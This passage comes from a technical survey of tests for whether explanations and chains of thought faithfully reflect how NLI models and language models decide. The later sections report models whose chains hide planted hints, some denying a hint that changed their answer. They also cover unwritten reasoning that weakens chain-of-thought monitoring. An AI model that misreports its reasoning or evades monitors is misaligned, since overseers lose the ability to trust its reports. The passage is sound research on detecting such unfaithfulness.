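| Joint rationalizing | 63.8% | 48.6% | 31.1% |
| Separate reasoning | 61.2% | 58.3% | 35.6% |
| Separate rationalizing | 67.3% | 55.0% | 37.0% |

The test would have counted a paraphrase of the inserted word as an omission, but a hand check of 800 cases found no paraphrases. The last column doesn't estimate how often ordinary explanations are unfaithful, because the test searches for failures and would probably find more with more attempts per pair. Some of the edited sentences are also odd, and a model may behave unusually on them. But the test misses every kind of unfaithfulness except leaving out an inserted word.

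Atanasova and colleagues themselves object that an insertion might shift the model's attention to another part of the input, which then decides the label. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) report a possible example in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*. The premise has an older man sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and the hypothesis is "An older man is outdoors". Qwen2.5-72B, a large language model, gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. When "greyish" was inserted before "building", the model gave "entailment" 93.8% and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. Perhaps the sweeping did decide the new label, and "greyish" only led the model to give it more weight.

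Atanasova and colleagues reply that the explanation should still mention the insertion, because the label changed when they made it. They also expect such shifts to be rare with insertions, though they didn't check. They are right that the explanation is incomplete, since someone who read only the explanation would wrongly expect the same label for a building of any colour. But an explanation that mentions the sweeping may give one real cause and omit another, which is a lesser fault than inventing a cause, and the counterfactual test doesn't distinguish between the two.

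### Explanations that mention everything

A model could pass the counterfactual test every time by repeating its whole input as the explanation. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, argue that an informative explanation must mention words that matter more often than words that don't. They therefore measure how far each insertion moves the model's probabilities, even if the label stays the same, and correlate this with whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. If *P* and *Q* are the probabilities before and after the insertion, the size of the move is

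TVD = ½ Σ |*P*(*y*) − *Q*(*y*)|

summed over the three labels. In one pair, the premise is "Three people are riding a carriage pulled by four horses" and the hypothesis is "The horses are scrawny". Inserting "joyous" before "horses" in the premise lowered Llama-2 70B's probability for neutral from 75.0% to 4.9%, raised contradiction from 23.6% to 94.4%, and left entailment at 0.1%. The move is ½ (0.701 + 0.708 + 0), or about 0.70. The model explained, "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny." This is a bad argument, since a thin horse can be happy, but it names the word that changed the label, and the measure rightly counts that in its favour.

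When Llama-2 models gave the label before the explanation, the correlation on e-SNLI was 0.245 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.227 for the 13-billion one and 0.411 for the 70-billion one. A correlation of zero would mean that the explanations carry no information about which insertions mattered. The 70-billion model's explanations still left out 29.3% of the insertions that changed its label. On ECQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, they left out 24.1%, but the correlation was just 0.083. These explanations tended to repeat much of the question, so they mentioned harmless insertions almost as often as influential ones.

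The correlation has its own bias, which depends on how common influential insertions are. Siegel and colleagues work this out in their 2025 study. Suppose long explanations mention 80% of the insertions that change the label and 20% of those that don't, while short ones mention 40% and 2%. If both kinds of insertion are equally common, their formula gives a correlation of 0.60 for the long explanations and 0.47 for the short ones. If there is only one influential insertion for every hundred harmless ones, the ranking reverses, with 0.15 for the long explanations and 0.25 for the short ones, even though the explanations are the same. Random insertions seldom change a label, so the correlation tends to favour shorter explanations.

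Their alternative, F-AUROC, scores explanations as detectors of influential words. They ask a model for explanations at several lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive, and record how often explanations of each length mention influential insertions and how often they mention harmless ones. The score is the area under the curve through these points and runs from 0.5 for uninformative explanations to 1 for perfect ones.

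The same study tested 75 language models from 13 families, most of them openly available, with 20,000 insertions in each of three datasets, including e-SNLI. Within each family, larger models scored higher, and all the measures rose with task accuracy. This is the broadest evidence on language models' explanations of NLI labels, and it suggests the T5 results from 2023 are too pessimistic for the better models that came later.

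Siegel and colleagues interpret the trend cautiously. On everyday tasks, an accurate model may well rely on the considerations a person would mention. If it has also learned to write explanations people find convincing, those explanations will often be right even if the model has no access to its own decision process. The researchers propose testing models on tasks with several plausible routes to the answer, where a convincing explanation could easily describe a route the model didn't take.

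Their insertion test also can't detect redundant reasons, such as the stick and the sitting posture in the bench example, because adding the second reason hardly affects the label. Since they inserted only adjectives and adverbs, the results don't cover nouns or verbs, on which the label largely depends in pairs such as the one about the dog and the frisbee.

### Turning the explanation into a new input

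The second test by Atanasova and colleagues checks whether the stated reasons are sufficient for the label. It uses the templates common in e-SNLI. If an explanation has the form "just because X does not mean Y", the test makes X the new premise and Y the new hypothesis, and the model should still answer "neutral".

In one example, the premise has many people standing outside a building and talking, and the hypothesis says that they are having a chat before going into the work building. The model labeled this pair "neutral" and gave the explanation "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." But it labeled the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat" as "entailment", which contradicts that explanation. A better explanation would have been that the premise doesn't indicate that the people are about to go in to work.

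The test needs an X and a Y that are both full sentences, which many explanations don't provide. Atanasova and colleagues could rebuild fewer than half of the inputs:

| Setup | Inputs rebuilt | Label changed, as a share of all pairs | As a share of rebuilt inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reasoning | 39.5% | 7.7% | 19% |
| Joint rationalizing | 44.9% | 7.8% | 17% |
| Separate reasoning | 40.0% | 9.7% | 24% |
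| Separate rationalizing | 43.3% | 9.3% | 21% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, better indicates how often the stated reason fails when the test can be run. But the explanations that can be tested may not be typical, so the rate could be higher or lower for the rest.

No setup was consistently more faithful than the others, even though in the separate setups the network that chooses the label reads the explanation first. On e-SNLI, the separate setups did slightly worse than the joint setups in both tests. But on ComVE, where the task is to pick the sentence that violates common sense, they did better in the reconstruction test.

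### Do the label and the explanation depend on the same words?

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, obtained more favourable results with a T5 model that writes the label and explanation as one output. They reasoned that if the model connects the two internally, whatever disturbs one should disturb the other.

The researchers first added increasing amounts of random noise to the vectors for the input words. They judged each set of explanations by how much it helped another T5 model predict the correct labels. The labels and explanations both stayed stable at low noise and broke down at similar noise levels.

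They then ranked the input words by how strongly a small change in each word's vector would affect the label, hid the top 10%, 20% or 30%, and retrained the model. Hiding these words damaged the explanations more than hiding random words did, and hiding the words most important to the explanation also damaged the labels more than hiding random ones. The model passed both tests on e-SNLI and on two versions of a question-answering dataset.

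These results are compatible with the failures that Atanasova and colleagues found. The association tests average over a whole dataset, while the counterfactual test checks whether individual explanations omit a decisive word. In the blue suit example, the label and explanation might both depend on "man" and "tall", while only the label depends on "blue".

Wiegreffe and colleagues describe the association between label and explanation as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. An explanation invented to justify whatever label came out would still tend to pass the test, because when noise changes the label, the explanation has to justify a different one. Sia and colleagues similarly object that changing the label given to a generator can alter its explanation enough to earn a high score, whether or not the original explanation was faithful.

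### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that all of these tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they only compare a model's outputs with one another. A model could use entirely separate parameters to produce a label and an explanation that fit together, or use the same parameters for both and contradict itself. When they ran existing tests on the same 11 language models and five tasks, the results differed widely, which would be surprising if the tests all measured one property.

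Parcalabescu and Frank's measure, CC-SHAP, checks whether the same input words contribute to both the label and the explanation, without needing edits designed to change the answer. It estimates a Shapley value for each word, once for the label and once for the explanation. This value is the average change in the model's output when the word is added to various subsets of the other words. Parcalabescu and Frank found that models tuned for chat were more self-consistent than their base versions, but they could neither find nor rule out an effect of model size.

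"On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations" holds that an explanation can be faithful only if the input words contribute similarly to the label and to the explanation. This seems too strict. To write "The suit is black, not blue", a model has to draw on "suit" for its grammar and subject, although the label may depend almost entirely on the two colours. The paper presents CC-SHAP, its measure of this similarity, as a step closer to the model's internals, not as a measure of faithfulness.

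Siegel and colleagues answer the general objection in their 2024 paper. If changing a word changes the model's probabilities, we have learned that its decision process depends on that word in that context, and we can check whether the explanation reflects this. They add that looking inside a model does not guarantee a sound test. One method used a model's internal states to detect answers that contradicted its internal representation of the truth, but it often picked up unrelated features.

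Edits to the input can expose an unfaithful explanation, as Siegel and colleagues argue. Swapping the dog for a robot showed that the frisbee proof doesn't describe how the counting classifier decides. But Parcalabescu and Frank's objection holds for explanations that pass such tests, because two models can write identical text and still reason differently, like the stepwise and skip-step models of Wang and colleagues.

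### Explanations that contradict each other

A model can also give itself away by explaining similar pairs in incompatible ways. Camburu and colleagues built a program to find such cases:

1. It takes an explanation the model has written and turns it into a contradictory one, by deleting "not" or by moving its content into a template for another label.
2. A separate network, trained to work backwards from a premise and an explanation, writes a hypothesis that might lead the model to produce the contradictory explanation.
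3. The program gives the model the original premise with this new hypothesis and checks whether the model writes exactly the contradictory explanation.

In one example, the premise is "A guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair". For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model answered "entailment" because "Snowboarding is done outside". For "The guy is outside", it answered "contradiction" because "Snowboarding is not done outside". The program found 1,044 such conflicts from the 9,824 pairs in SNLI's test set. After removing duplicates and allowing for unrealistic hypotheses, Camburu and colleagues estimated that about 443 were distinct and realistic, a success rate of 4.5%. Their attempts to find conflicts by hand had all failed.

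The two explanations contradict each other, but Camburu and colleagues point out that both could still be faithful. A model might really treat snowboarding as an outdoor activity in one case and an indoor activity in the other. Both explanations would then be accurate, and the fault would lie in the decision process.

The explanation probably does reflect what decided the label here, because this model computes its label from the explanation alone. Once it had written that snowboarding is not done outside, "contradiction" was the natural label. It is unknown why the model wrote that sentence. Inconsistency is therefore a good reason to distrust a system, but it doesn't show whether the problem is in the explanations or the decisions.

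### Checking whether the classifier follows the stated logic

Sia and colleagues devised a test of whether an NLI classifier's predictions are consistent with the logic of an explanation. They extract the relation the explanation states between two expressions, substitute one expression for the other in the hypothesis, and work out what the new label should be. If the classifier gives a different label, the explanation doesn't match its behaviour.

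For example, if a classifier labels "The dog is barking at the girl" as entailed and the explanation is "The dog is an animal", the new hypothesis is "The animal is barking at the girl", and the label should stay the same. For a neutral pair, the test makes two new hypotheses. In the surgery pair, the explanation is "Not every patient is a man". Replacing "man" with "patient" in the hypothesis should give entailment, while the version that keeps "man" should stay neutral.

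For contradiction, the rule is that replacing the conflicting expression should produce entailment. This works if the premise describes a man in a black suit and the hypothesis is "A man in a blue suit", but it fails if the hypothesis is "A tall person in a blue suit". Suppose a classifier relies on the colours, and the explanation correctly reports that black is not blue. The substitution gives "A tall person in a black suit", which a good classifier would label neutral because the man's height is unknown. The test would then wrongly count against the explanation. Sia and colleagues assume that the stated relation is sufficient to explain the label, but refuting one part of a hypothesis doesn't show whether the other parts are true.

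In Sia and colleagues' main experiments, the premises were photographs instead of captions, and a separate network wrote the explanations for an image-and-text classifier. The test gave higher average scores to explanations from a generator that received the photograph, hypothesis and label (0.126) than to those from generators that received only one of these (−0.055 to −0.245). It was also better than older measures at separating cases where people agreed with the classifier's label for the new hypothesis from cases where they disagreed. Sia and colleagues expected this advantage because the comparison closely resembles the way their score is calculated. They also excluded cases where people's own labels didn't follow the logical rules, and without that filter the results were negative.

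### Newer tests, and training for faithfulness

Some recent tests edit the explanation instead of the input. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) describes one that changes a model's explanation just enough to support a different label, then gives the model the edited explanation and the original question in a new session. If the model switches to the new label, the original explanation counts as faithful. But a model that follows any explanation it is given would also do very well on this test, regardless of what decided its answer when it was given no explanation.

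Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, used simple word-weighting classifiers to identify the words in each text that supported or opposed a label, then checked which of them appeared in explanations from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. When DeepSeek-R1 was right, its explanations mentioned more of the supporting words and fewer of the opposing ones than when it was wrong. The texts were film reviews, news items and encyclopedia-style entries, so the result may not carry over to NLI. The classifiers also identify words that are good evidence for a label in general, and DeepSeek-R1 may have relied on others.

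We can also train models to improve the score. Hase and colleagues tried this in 2020 by training joint models together with the observer, rewarding explanations that helped the observer predict the label from the sentences and penalising those that gave the label away on their own. With their more stable training method, the score for joint reasoning on SNLI rose from −15.8 to −10.1, so the explanations were less misleading but still did more harm than good. The score for joint rationalizing fell from 4.3 to 3.0, a change well within the margin of error.

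The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes a graph-guided method, published in 2025, that uses highlighted input words to steer the written explanation towards what influenced the model's decision. This addresses a gap in the four setups, where the generator learns only from human justifications. The highlights are themselves estimates, though, and any errors in them will carry over into the explanation.

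Training directly on a test is riskier. Siegel and colleagues warn that a model rewarded for passing the counterfactual test could learn to repeat its input. A model rewarded for the correlation could learn to mention only adjectives and adverbs, since the researchers insert only those words. They worry most about a model that learns to explain itself faithfully except when people would disapprove of its real reasons.

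### What carries over to proofs with several steps

None of these studies tested a multi-step proof, so their failure rates may not hold for one. A single sentence often has room for only one reason, so it may omit an influential word that a proof would include. But the main concern still applies, because a proof generator trained on EntailmentBank learns to imitate good arguments, just as the T5 models learned to imitate good one-sentence justifications. If the generator runs beside a separate classifier, the two don't share a network, so there is less reason than in the joint setups to expect the proof to reflect what decided the label.

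The counterfactual test would be almost useless for such proofs without changes. A proof starts with the premise and ends with the hypothesis or its negation, so any inserted word will appear in it. Checking only the middle steps is of limited help, because they often copy details from earlier steps. In the frisbee proof, "in the snow" appears in the first inferred sentence, before the proof uses it.

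Requiring proofs to be valid also limits what they can reveal about a classifier's reasons. When the suit in the hypothesis becomes blue, any valid proof of the contradiction has to use the colour, because a proof that ignored it would also refute "A tall person in a suit", which the premise leaves open. The proof would therefore pass for every classifier that changed its label, whatever the reason for the change. In the "greyish" example, the colour of the building has no bearing on whether the man is outdoors, so no valid proof can explain why the label changed.

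The reconstruction test is easier to adapt, because each step of a proof is already a small entailment problem. We could give the classifier the sentences a step cites as the premise and the step's conclusion as the hypothesis. If it rejects a step, we have some reason to doubt it relied on that inference, though the unfamiliar wording could also cause the rejection. We learn much less if it accepts every step. The counting classifier would accept all four steps of the frisbee proof, since each conclusion shares at least eight words with the sentences its step cites.

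A proof makes more testable claims than a single-sentence explanation. The frisbee proof implies that the label depends on the dog, the frisbee and the snow, and a researcher can change each of these separately. To avoid rewarding proofs that cite everything, the researcher should also change details that appear in the proof but play no part in its reasoning, and check whether changing the cited reasons affects the label more.

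## Does a label depend on reasoning written before it?

An explanation is more likely to be faithful if the system computes the label from it. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) built such a system from two separately trained networks, a design they called *explain-then-predict*. The first network writes an explanation from the premise and hypothesis, and the second chooses a label after reading only that explanation. The conflicting statements about whether snowboarding is done outside came from a system of this design.

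The labeling network never receives the two sentences, so they can affect the label only through the explanation. This restriction lowers accuracy somewhat. The best explain-then-predict model labeled 81.7% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 84.0% for a model that predicted the label from the pair and then explained it. But explain-then-predict produced better explanations. When Camburu and colleagues graded the explanations that came with correct labels among the first 100 test pairs, it scored 64% and the other model 35%. Part of the gain came from an attention mechanism that the other model lacked, since a version of explain-then-predict without it scored 50%.

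Camburu and colleagues concluded that when explain-then-predict gives a correct label, we can be more confident that it does so for the right reasons. They also trained a network to write explanations from the hypothesis alone. It got about 7 of 100 explanations right, though a similar network got 66 of the same 100 labels right. So the clues in SNLI's hypotheses that reveal the label are not enough to write a good explanation. But a system that has both sentences could still choose "contradiction" because of the word "not", then take the details of its explanation from the premise. Camburu's later thesis left open how to verify that the explanations describe the model's decisions.

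### A label hidden in the wording

Kumar and Talukdar doubt that explain-then-predict differs much from explaining a label afterwards. The network that writes the explanation learns to explain the correct label, so it must first infer that label. Human explanations in e-SNLI tend to follow templates associated with the label. The writing network learns these templates too, so the labeling network only has to recognise them.

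Suppose the writing network chooses a label by counting shared words, as the counting classifier does. For the frisbee pair it chooses "entailment" and writes "A frisbee is a toy", because entailment explanations often have the form "X is a Y". The labeling network then returns "entailment" because the explanation contains "is a". The label was computed from the explanation, but it would have been the same if the explanation had been "A trumpet is an instrument".

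Camburu and colleagues had noticed that explain-then-predict relies on e-SNLI's explanations revealing their label. "A woman is a person" explains equally well why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park", so nobody could choose between the two labels from that explanation alone. The design works because people usually phrase the contradiction differently, for example by saying that the park can't be empty of people when a woman is there. The labeling network can therefore ignore the facts that the explanations mention.

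The objection describes only a possibility. A network that writes one word at a time might instead find the link between frisbees and toys first, and that link might determine the wording. The output would look the same in both cases, so to tell them apart we have to keep the wording typical of a label and change the content.

### One explanation for each label

Kumar and Talukdar designed NILE to allow this kind of test. It has three generators, each a copy of the language model GPT-2 fine-tuned on human explanations for one label. Given the frisbee pair, the entailment generator might write that a frisbee is a toy, and the neutral generator that snow can lie on the ground in mild weather. A scorer built on RoBERTa then rates the explanations, and NILE predicts the label with the highest score.

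In the simplest version, the scorer rates each explanation separately. Another version also uses bad explanations as evidence. If the entailment generator can only come up with "A dog is a cat", the pair is probably a contradiction. The scorer therefore gives each explanation *t* two numbers, V₁(*t*) for the evidence that supports its claim and V₂(*t*) for the evidence against it, and combines them as follows:

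- *s*(E) = log[exp V₁(*t*ᴇ) + exp V₂(*t*ᴄ)]
- *s*(C) = log[exp V₁(*t*ᴄ) + exp V₂(*t*ᴇ)]
- *s*(N) = V₁(*t*ɴ)

The explanations for entailment and contradiction don't count as evidence for neutral. A bad neutral explanation doesn't count as evidence for entailment or contradiction, because it gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

A scorer that reads only the explanations was right on 84% to 88% of SNLI's test set, depending on the version. To improve accuracy, Kumar and Talukdar also gave it the premise and hypothesis, which reintroduced the leak in another form. The scorer could detect from the wording that an explanation supports entailment, predict from the two sentences whether the pair is an entailment, and score the explanation accordingly, without needing to check whether the explanation makes sense.

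Extra training examples were meant to keep the scorer from relying only on wording typical of a label. For a pair labeled entailment, the scorer was trained to rate the explanation written for that pair above entailment explanations taken from other pairs. All these explanations have wording typical of entailment, so that wording alone can't separate them.

| System | What determines the label | Correct on SNLI test |
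|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier, explanation attached afterwards | premise and hypothesis | 91.5% |
| Explain-then-predict, rebuilt with newer networks | one explanation | 86.2% |
| NILE, explanations only | three explanations | 84.1% |
| NILE without the extra training | the pair and three explanations | 90.9% |
| NILE with the extra training | the pair and three explanations | 90.7% |

The NILE figures are for the version that rates each explanation separately. It scores less than a point below the plain classifier on SNLI, but about six points below it on MNLI (72.9% against 79.3%), which it was not trained on.

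The plain classifier in the top row also uses NILE's generators. It picks a label from the two sentences, then displays the explanation from that label's generator. Five annotators judged about 81 of its first 100 explanations correct, compared with about 82 of NILE's. Readers would get almost the same text from both systems, even though the explanation has no effect on the plain classifier's label.

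### What happens when the explanations are wrong

Kumar and Talukdar then tested which parts of its input the scorer used by removing the explanations, removing the premise and hypothesis, or replacing each explanation with a random one written for the same label. The table gives the accuracy on SNLI's development set.

| Version | Unchanged | Explanations removed | Pair removed | Explanations shuffled |
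|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings, no extra training | 91.6% | 33.8% | 69.4% | 88.1% |
| All explanations read together, no extra training | 91.7% | 91.2% | 72.9% | 88.5% |
| Separate ratings, extra training | 91.3% | 33.8% | 46.1% | 35.3% |
| Evidence for and against, extra training | 91.2% | 33.8% | 40.7% | 31.6% |

Removing the explanations from the first version reduces accuracy to chance, but this would happen whether or not the label depended on what they say. The scorer rates each explanation separately, so without them its input is identical for every label. Shuffling the explanations, so that they describe different scenes, is a more informative test. Without the extra training, the system still got 88.1% right after shuffling, so it had used the explanations almost only as markers of which label to consider. With the extra training, shuffling reduced accuracy to about a third.

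This is an improvement, but the shuffling test closely resembles the extra training. Both use random explanations from other pairs, which are usually about something else. For the frisbee pair, "A trumpet is an instrument" is easy to reject because neither sentence mentions a trumpet. The scorer could learn to check that an explanation shares some words with the pair and still decide the label from the two sentences. "A frisbee is a kind of snow" would be a harder test because it has the right wording and topic but is false. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that other biases may remain, and they see NILE's main advantage as making such biases easy to test for.

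Even a scorer that makes full use of every explanation could rely on clues in the hypothesis, which it also receives. It might score the contradiction explanation higher partly because the hypothesis contains "not", and this influence would not appear in the explanation.

### Reasoning that a language model writes for itself

Like NILE's scorer, a large language model that writes a chain of thought before its label can read both the written reasoning and the original premise and hypothesis. It may compute the label from the chain, directly from the premise and hypothesis, or from both.

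Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested how much the chain matters by changing it. Their main model had 175 billion parameters, and its chains averaged four sentences. They made four kinds of change:

- They cut the chain after each sentence and asked for the answer at once.
- They put a mistake into one sentence and had the model continue from there.
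- They replaced the whole chain with dots, to see whether the extra room for computation helps even without any content.
- They reworded the chain, in case the model had hidden information in its phrasing.

None of the eight multiple-choice tasks Lanham and colleagues used was NLI. The closest was LogiQA, a set of logic questions from China's civil service examination. They summarised the first two tests with a number that is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where they cut the chain or inserted a mistake.

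| Task | After cutting | After a mistake | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On LogiQA, the chain often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, so it must have led the model away from correct answers about as often as towards them. On the easiest science questions, the model almost always gave the same answer with or without the chain.

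In one algebra question, the model followed an error inserted into its chain. The correct calculation takes 24% of 30% and gives 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Dots in place of the chain did not improve accuracy on any task, and rewording the chain made little difference. Both results suggest that the model used the chain's ordinary meaning when it used the chain at all.

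A model may also rely on some steps of a deduction more than others. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes experiments that corrupt single steps in deduction puzzles, bracket matching and arithmetic, and track the model's internal states. A step's influence on the answer peaks at a position the paper calls the "reasoning horizon". Testing one step of a long proof therefore gives little evidence about the others. The experiments include only chains that end in the correct answer, so they don't cover the errors that people most need explained.

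The nearest evidence on NLI itself concerns explanations that serve as examples. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* puts solved examples with explanations into the prompt, then assigns the explanations to the wrong examples, using e-SNLI and five other datasets. After the swap, the models kept some but not all of the benefit. As with NILE, part of the effect seems to come from the usual form of an explanation, regardless of its content. But these explanations were about the example pairs, so the result doesn't show how a model uses a chain about the pair it is labeling.

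### Planting a cue

A researcher can also plant a cue in the prompt, instead of changing the chain, and check whether the chain mentions it. In 2023 Turpin and others gave models example questions that hinted at a particular answer. According to Lanham and colleagues, the models' answers followed the hint while their chains gave other reasons. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites later work on reasoning models, which learn to write long chains before they answer. In that work, some models wrote that they saw no hint in a question, although the hint had changed their answer.

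Zaman and Srivastava (2025, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*) think researchers have concluded too much from such tests. A chain compresses a large computation into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out. A chain that omits the hint is incomplete, but the reasons it gives may be real. They repeated the test on three small models with three kinds of hint: a remark that a Stanford professor favours an answer, a tag in the prompt that contains the answer, and black squares that mark it. When the hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains didn't mention it.

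In one of their other tests on these chains, replacing a chain with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, with a maximum of 60%. Those answers did depend on the chain, but at least 40% of the answers in every setting stayed the same without it. With a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and the tag that contained the answer, nearly all the answers stayed the same.

To separate the two routes to an answer, Zaman and Srivastava measured how much of the hint's influence passes through the chain. Suppose a model labels the frisbee pair "entailment", but with a professor's hint it switches to "neutral" and writes, "Snow can lie on the ground on a mild day, so the weather need not be cold." The chain never mentions the professor. The researcher can now combine prompts and chains in ways that would not occur naturally. The probabilities here are invented:

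| Hint in the prompt? | Chain | Probability of "neutral" |
|---|---|---|
| no | written without the hint | 0.10 |
| yes | written without the hint | 0.30 |
| no | written with the hint | 0.60 |

The hint's direct effect, measured by changing only the prompt, is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. Its indirect effect, measured by changing only the chain, is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. In this example, the professor's hint affects the label mostly through the remark about snow.

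With the professor's hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect for all three small models on all three datasets, though its size relative to the direct effect varied. The direct effect was generally larger with the tag, while the indirect effect was generally larger with the black squares. When Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, was given the tag, the chains it wrote made the hinted answer less likely.

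So a chain that doesn't mention a cue may still affect the label. However, the indirect effect shows only that the label depends on the chain, not that the chain gives the full reason for it. In the frisbee example, the remark about snow is sensible and does lead to "neutral", but the model would not have made it without the professor cue. A reader of the chain would wrongly expect the model to raise the same doubt about snow whenever it is given this pair. Under the conditions for a faithful proof, the chain passes the removal test but omits a decisive factor.

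Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains for each question and measured how often at least one mentioned the hint. With the professor's hint and 16 samples, the rate was almost 90% for one model. They take this as a sign that the model detects the hint but often lacks room to mention it. I put less weight on this result than they do.

If each chain independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 chains would include at least one mention 89% of the time, but a reader who saw only one chain would usually miss it. Drawing more samples hardly increased the chance of finding a mention of the tag or the black squares, which Zaman and Srivastava regard as evidence that the omissions were not just luck. But a 0.5% chance per chain would also give a nearly flat curve, reaching only 8% after 16 samples.

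A language model checked which chains mentioned the hint, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated some of their other tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

### Erasing a step from the model

Changing the text of a chain doesn't change what the model knows. If we delete "A frisbee is a plastic toy", the model can still recall the fact and use it. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore tried to remove the fact from the model itself. Their method works as follows:

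1. The model writes a chain and answers the question.
2. The researchers adjust some of the model's weights so that the content words of one step become less likely.
3. They check that the model still answers other questions as before.
4. They ask the original question again, without a chain, and see whether the answer has changed.

The experiments covered four models and four question-answering datasets, using only questions that a model answered the same way with and without a written chain of reasoning. Erasing a step from the chain changed the answer to between 22% and 71% of the questions, depending on the model and dataset. Inserting a mistake changed the answer to between 16% and 65%. Erasing a step changed more answers than inserting a mistake in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

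Tutek and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound on how many chains are faithful. If erasing a step doesn't change the answer, the method may have failed to remove the information, or the model may have had another good reason for the same answer. A changed answer is better evidence, but it can also mislead because some steps just state the answer. Erasing one of those could change the answer without showing that the model used the reasoning before it.

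Human ratings of how well a step supports the answer correlated only weakly (0.15) with the effect of erasing that step.

This test measures something different from cutting the chain short, because the model writes no chain when it answers the second time. It shows whether the model uses the information in a step even without writing that step down. A chain could pass this test and still have no influence on the label, if it accurately described a decision the model reached without using the chain.

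### When the model doesn't need the chain

Ordinary NLI pairs don't require written reasoning. The plain classifier in Kumar and Talukdar's comparison, a small network by today's standards, labeled 91.5% of SNLI correctly in a single pass. Lanham and colleagues found that models rely less on their written reasoning when a task is easy for them. On seven of their eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing out its reasoning more often than a 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, models also relied less on the reasoning when they were larger or the sums were easier.

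Newer models can do much more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better unwritten reasoning to more accurate text prediction after pretraining and to some architectural changes. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models solved problems that would take about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

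If a model can reach its label without the chain of reasoning, the chain is weaker evidence of why it chose that label. Removing the chain leaves the label unchanged, just as removing the stick does when the sitting posture is enough for "contradiction". The model can also write any chain that ends in the right label without losing accuracy, so requiring the right label does little to make the chain accurate.

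Tests that insert mistakes also become harder to interpret. Suppose a model labels the frisbee pair "entailment" directly from the two sentences, then writes a chain that agrees. If we change one line to "A frisbee is a metal tool", the model may switch to "neutral". That would show a bad chain can overrule the direct judgement, but the original chain may have contributed nothing to the original label. Tutek and colleagues raise a similar concern about inserted mistakes.

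A chain is more informative when the model needs it to reach its answer. Dhoot's *Where does hint following and concealment arise* reports that eleven models readily followed simple hints, but wrote out the calculation in their chains when a hint required one. By this reasoning, the chain for a deduction with many steps should be better evidence than the chain for an SNLI pair. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor, and that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly. Someone who needs a label to depend on its written reasoning might therefore choose the smaller model.

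Even when a model needs its chain of thought to reach a label, the chain may not fully explain that label. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes several levels of necessity and separates the steps a model took from its reasons for giving an answer. For example, a model might need to write out a long deduction but choose its starting facts because of a hint. The deduction would show how the model got from those facts to the label, but not why it chose them.

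Researchers can also try to make the model depend more on what it writes, for example by having it split a question into smaller questions and answer those. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), corrupting the reasoning changed the final answer much more often with this method than with an ordinary chain of thought.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an additional training stage that rewards chains for being informative about the model's output. This training made the chains more relevant to the final answer, even in models whose chains nobody had deliberately degraded. The reward has a weakness for NLI, because an explanation's wording alone can reveal the label, as it does in e-SNLI. A model could earn much of the reward by writing "X is a Y" for every entailment, whether or not X and Y affected its decision.

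## What changes when fixed rules compute the label from the steps?

A language model that writes out its reasoning still produces the label itself, and it may do so directly from the premise and hypothesis. Some systems therefore use networks only for a series of small judgements, and a fixed rule, simple enough to apply by hand, turns those judgements into the label. There is no need to test whether the label depends on the judgements, because the rule has no other input. Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos (2021) call their system, ProoFVer, "faithful by construction" for this reason. Such systems go further than NLProofS, where a small trained classifier predicts the label from two proof scores, or NILE, where a trained network scores the explanations.

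### Labeling a sentence piece by piece

The simplest design splits one of the two texts into small parts, called atoms, and labels each part separately. Stacey, Dubossarsky and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models*, split the hypothesis. Their rules are:

- If any atom contradicts the premise, the label is contradiction.
- If no atom contradicts the premise but at least one is neutral, the label is neutral.
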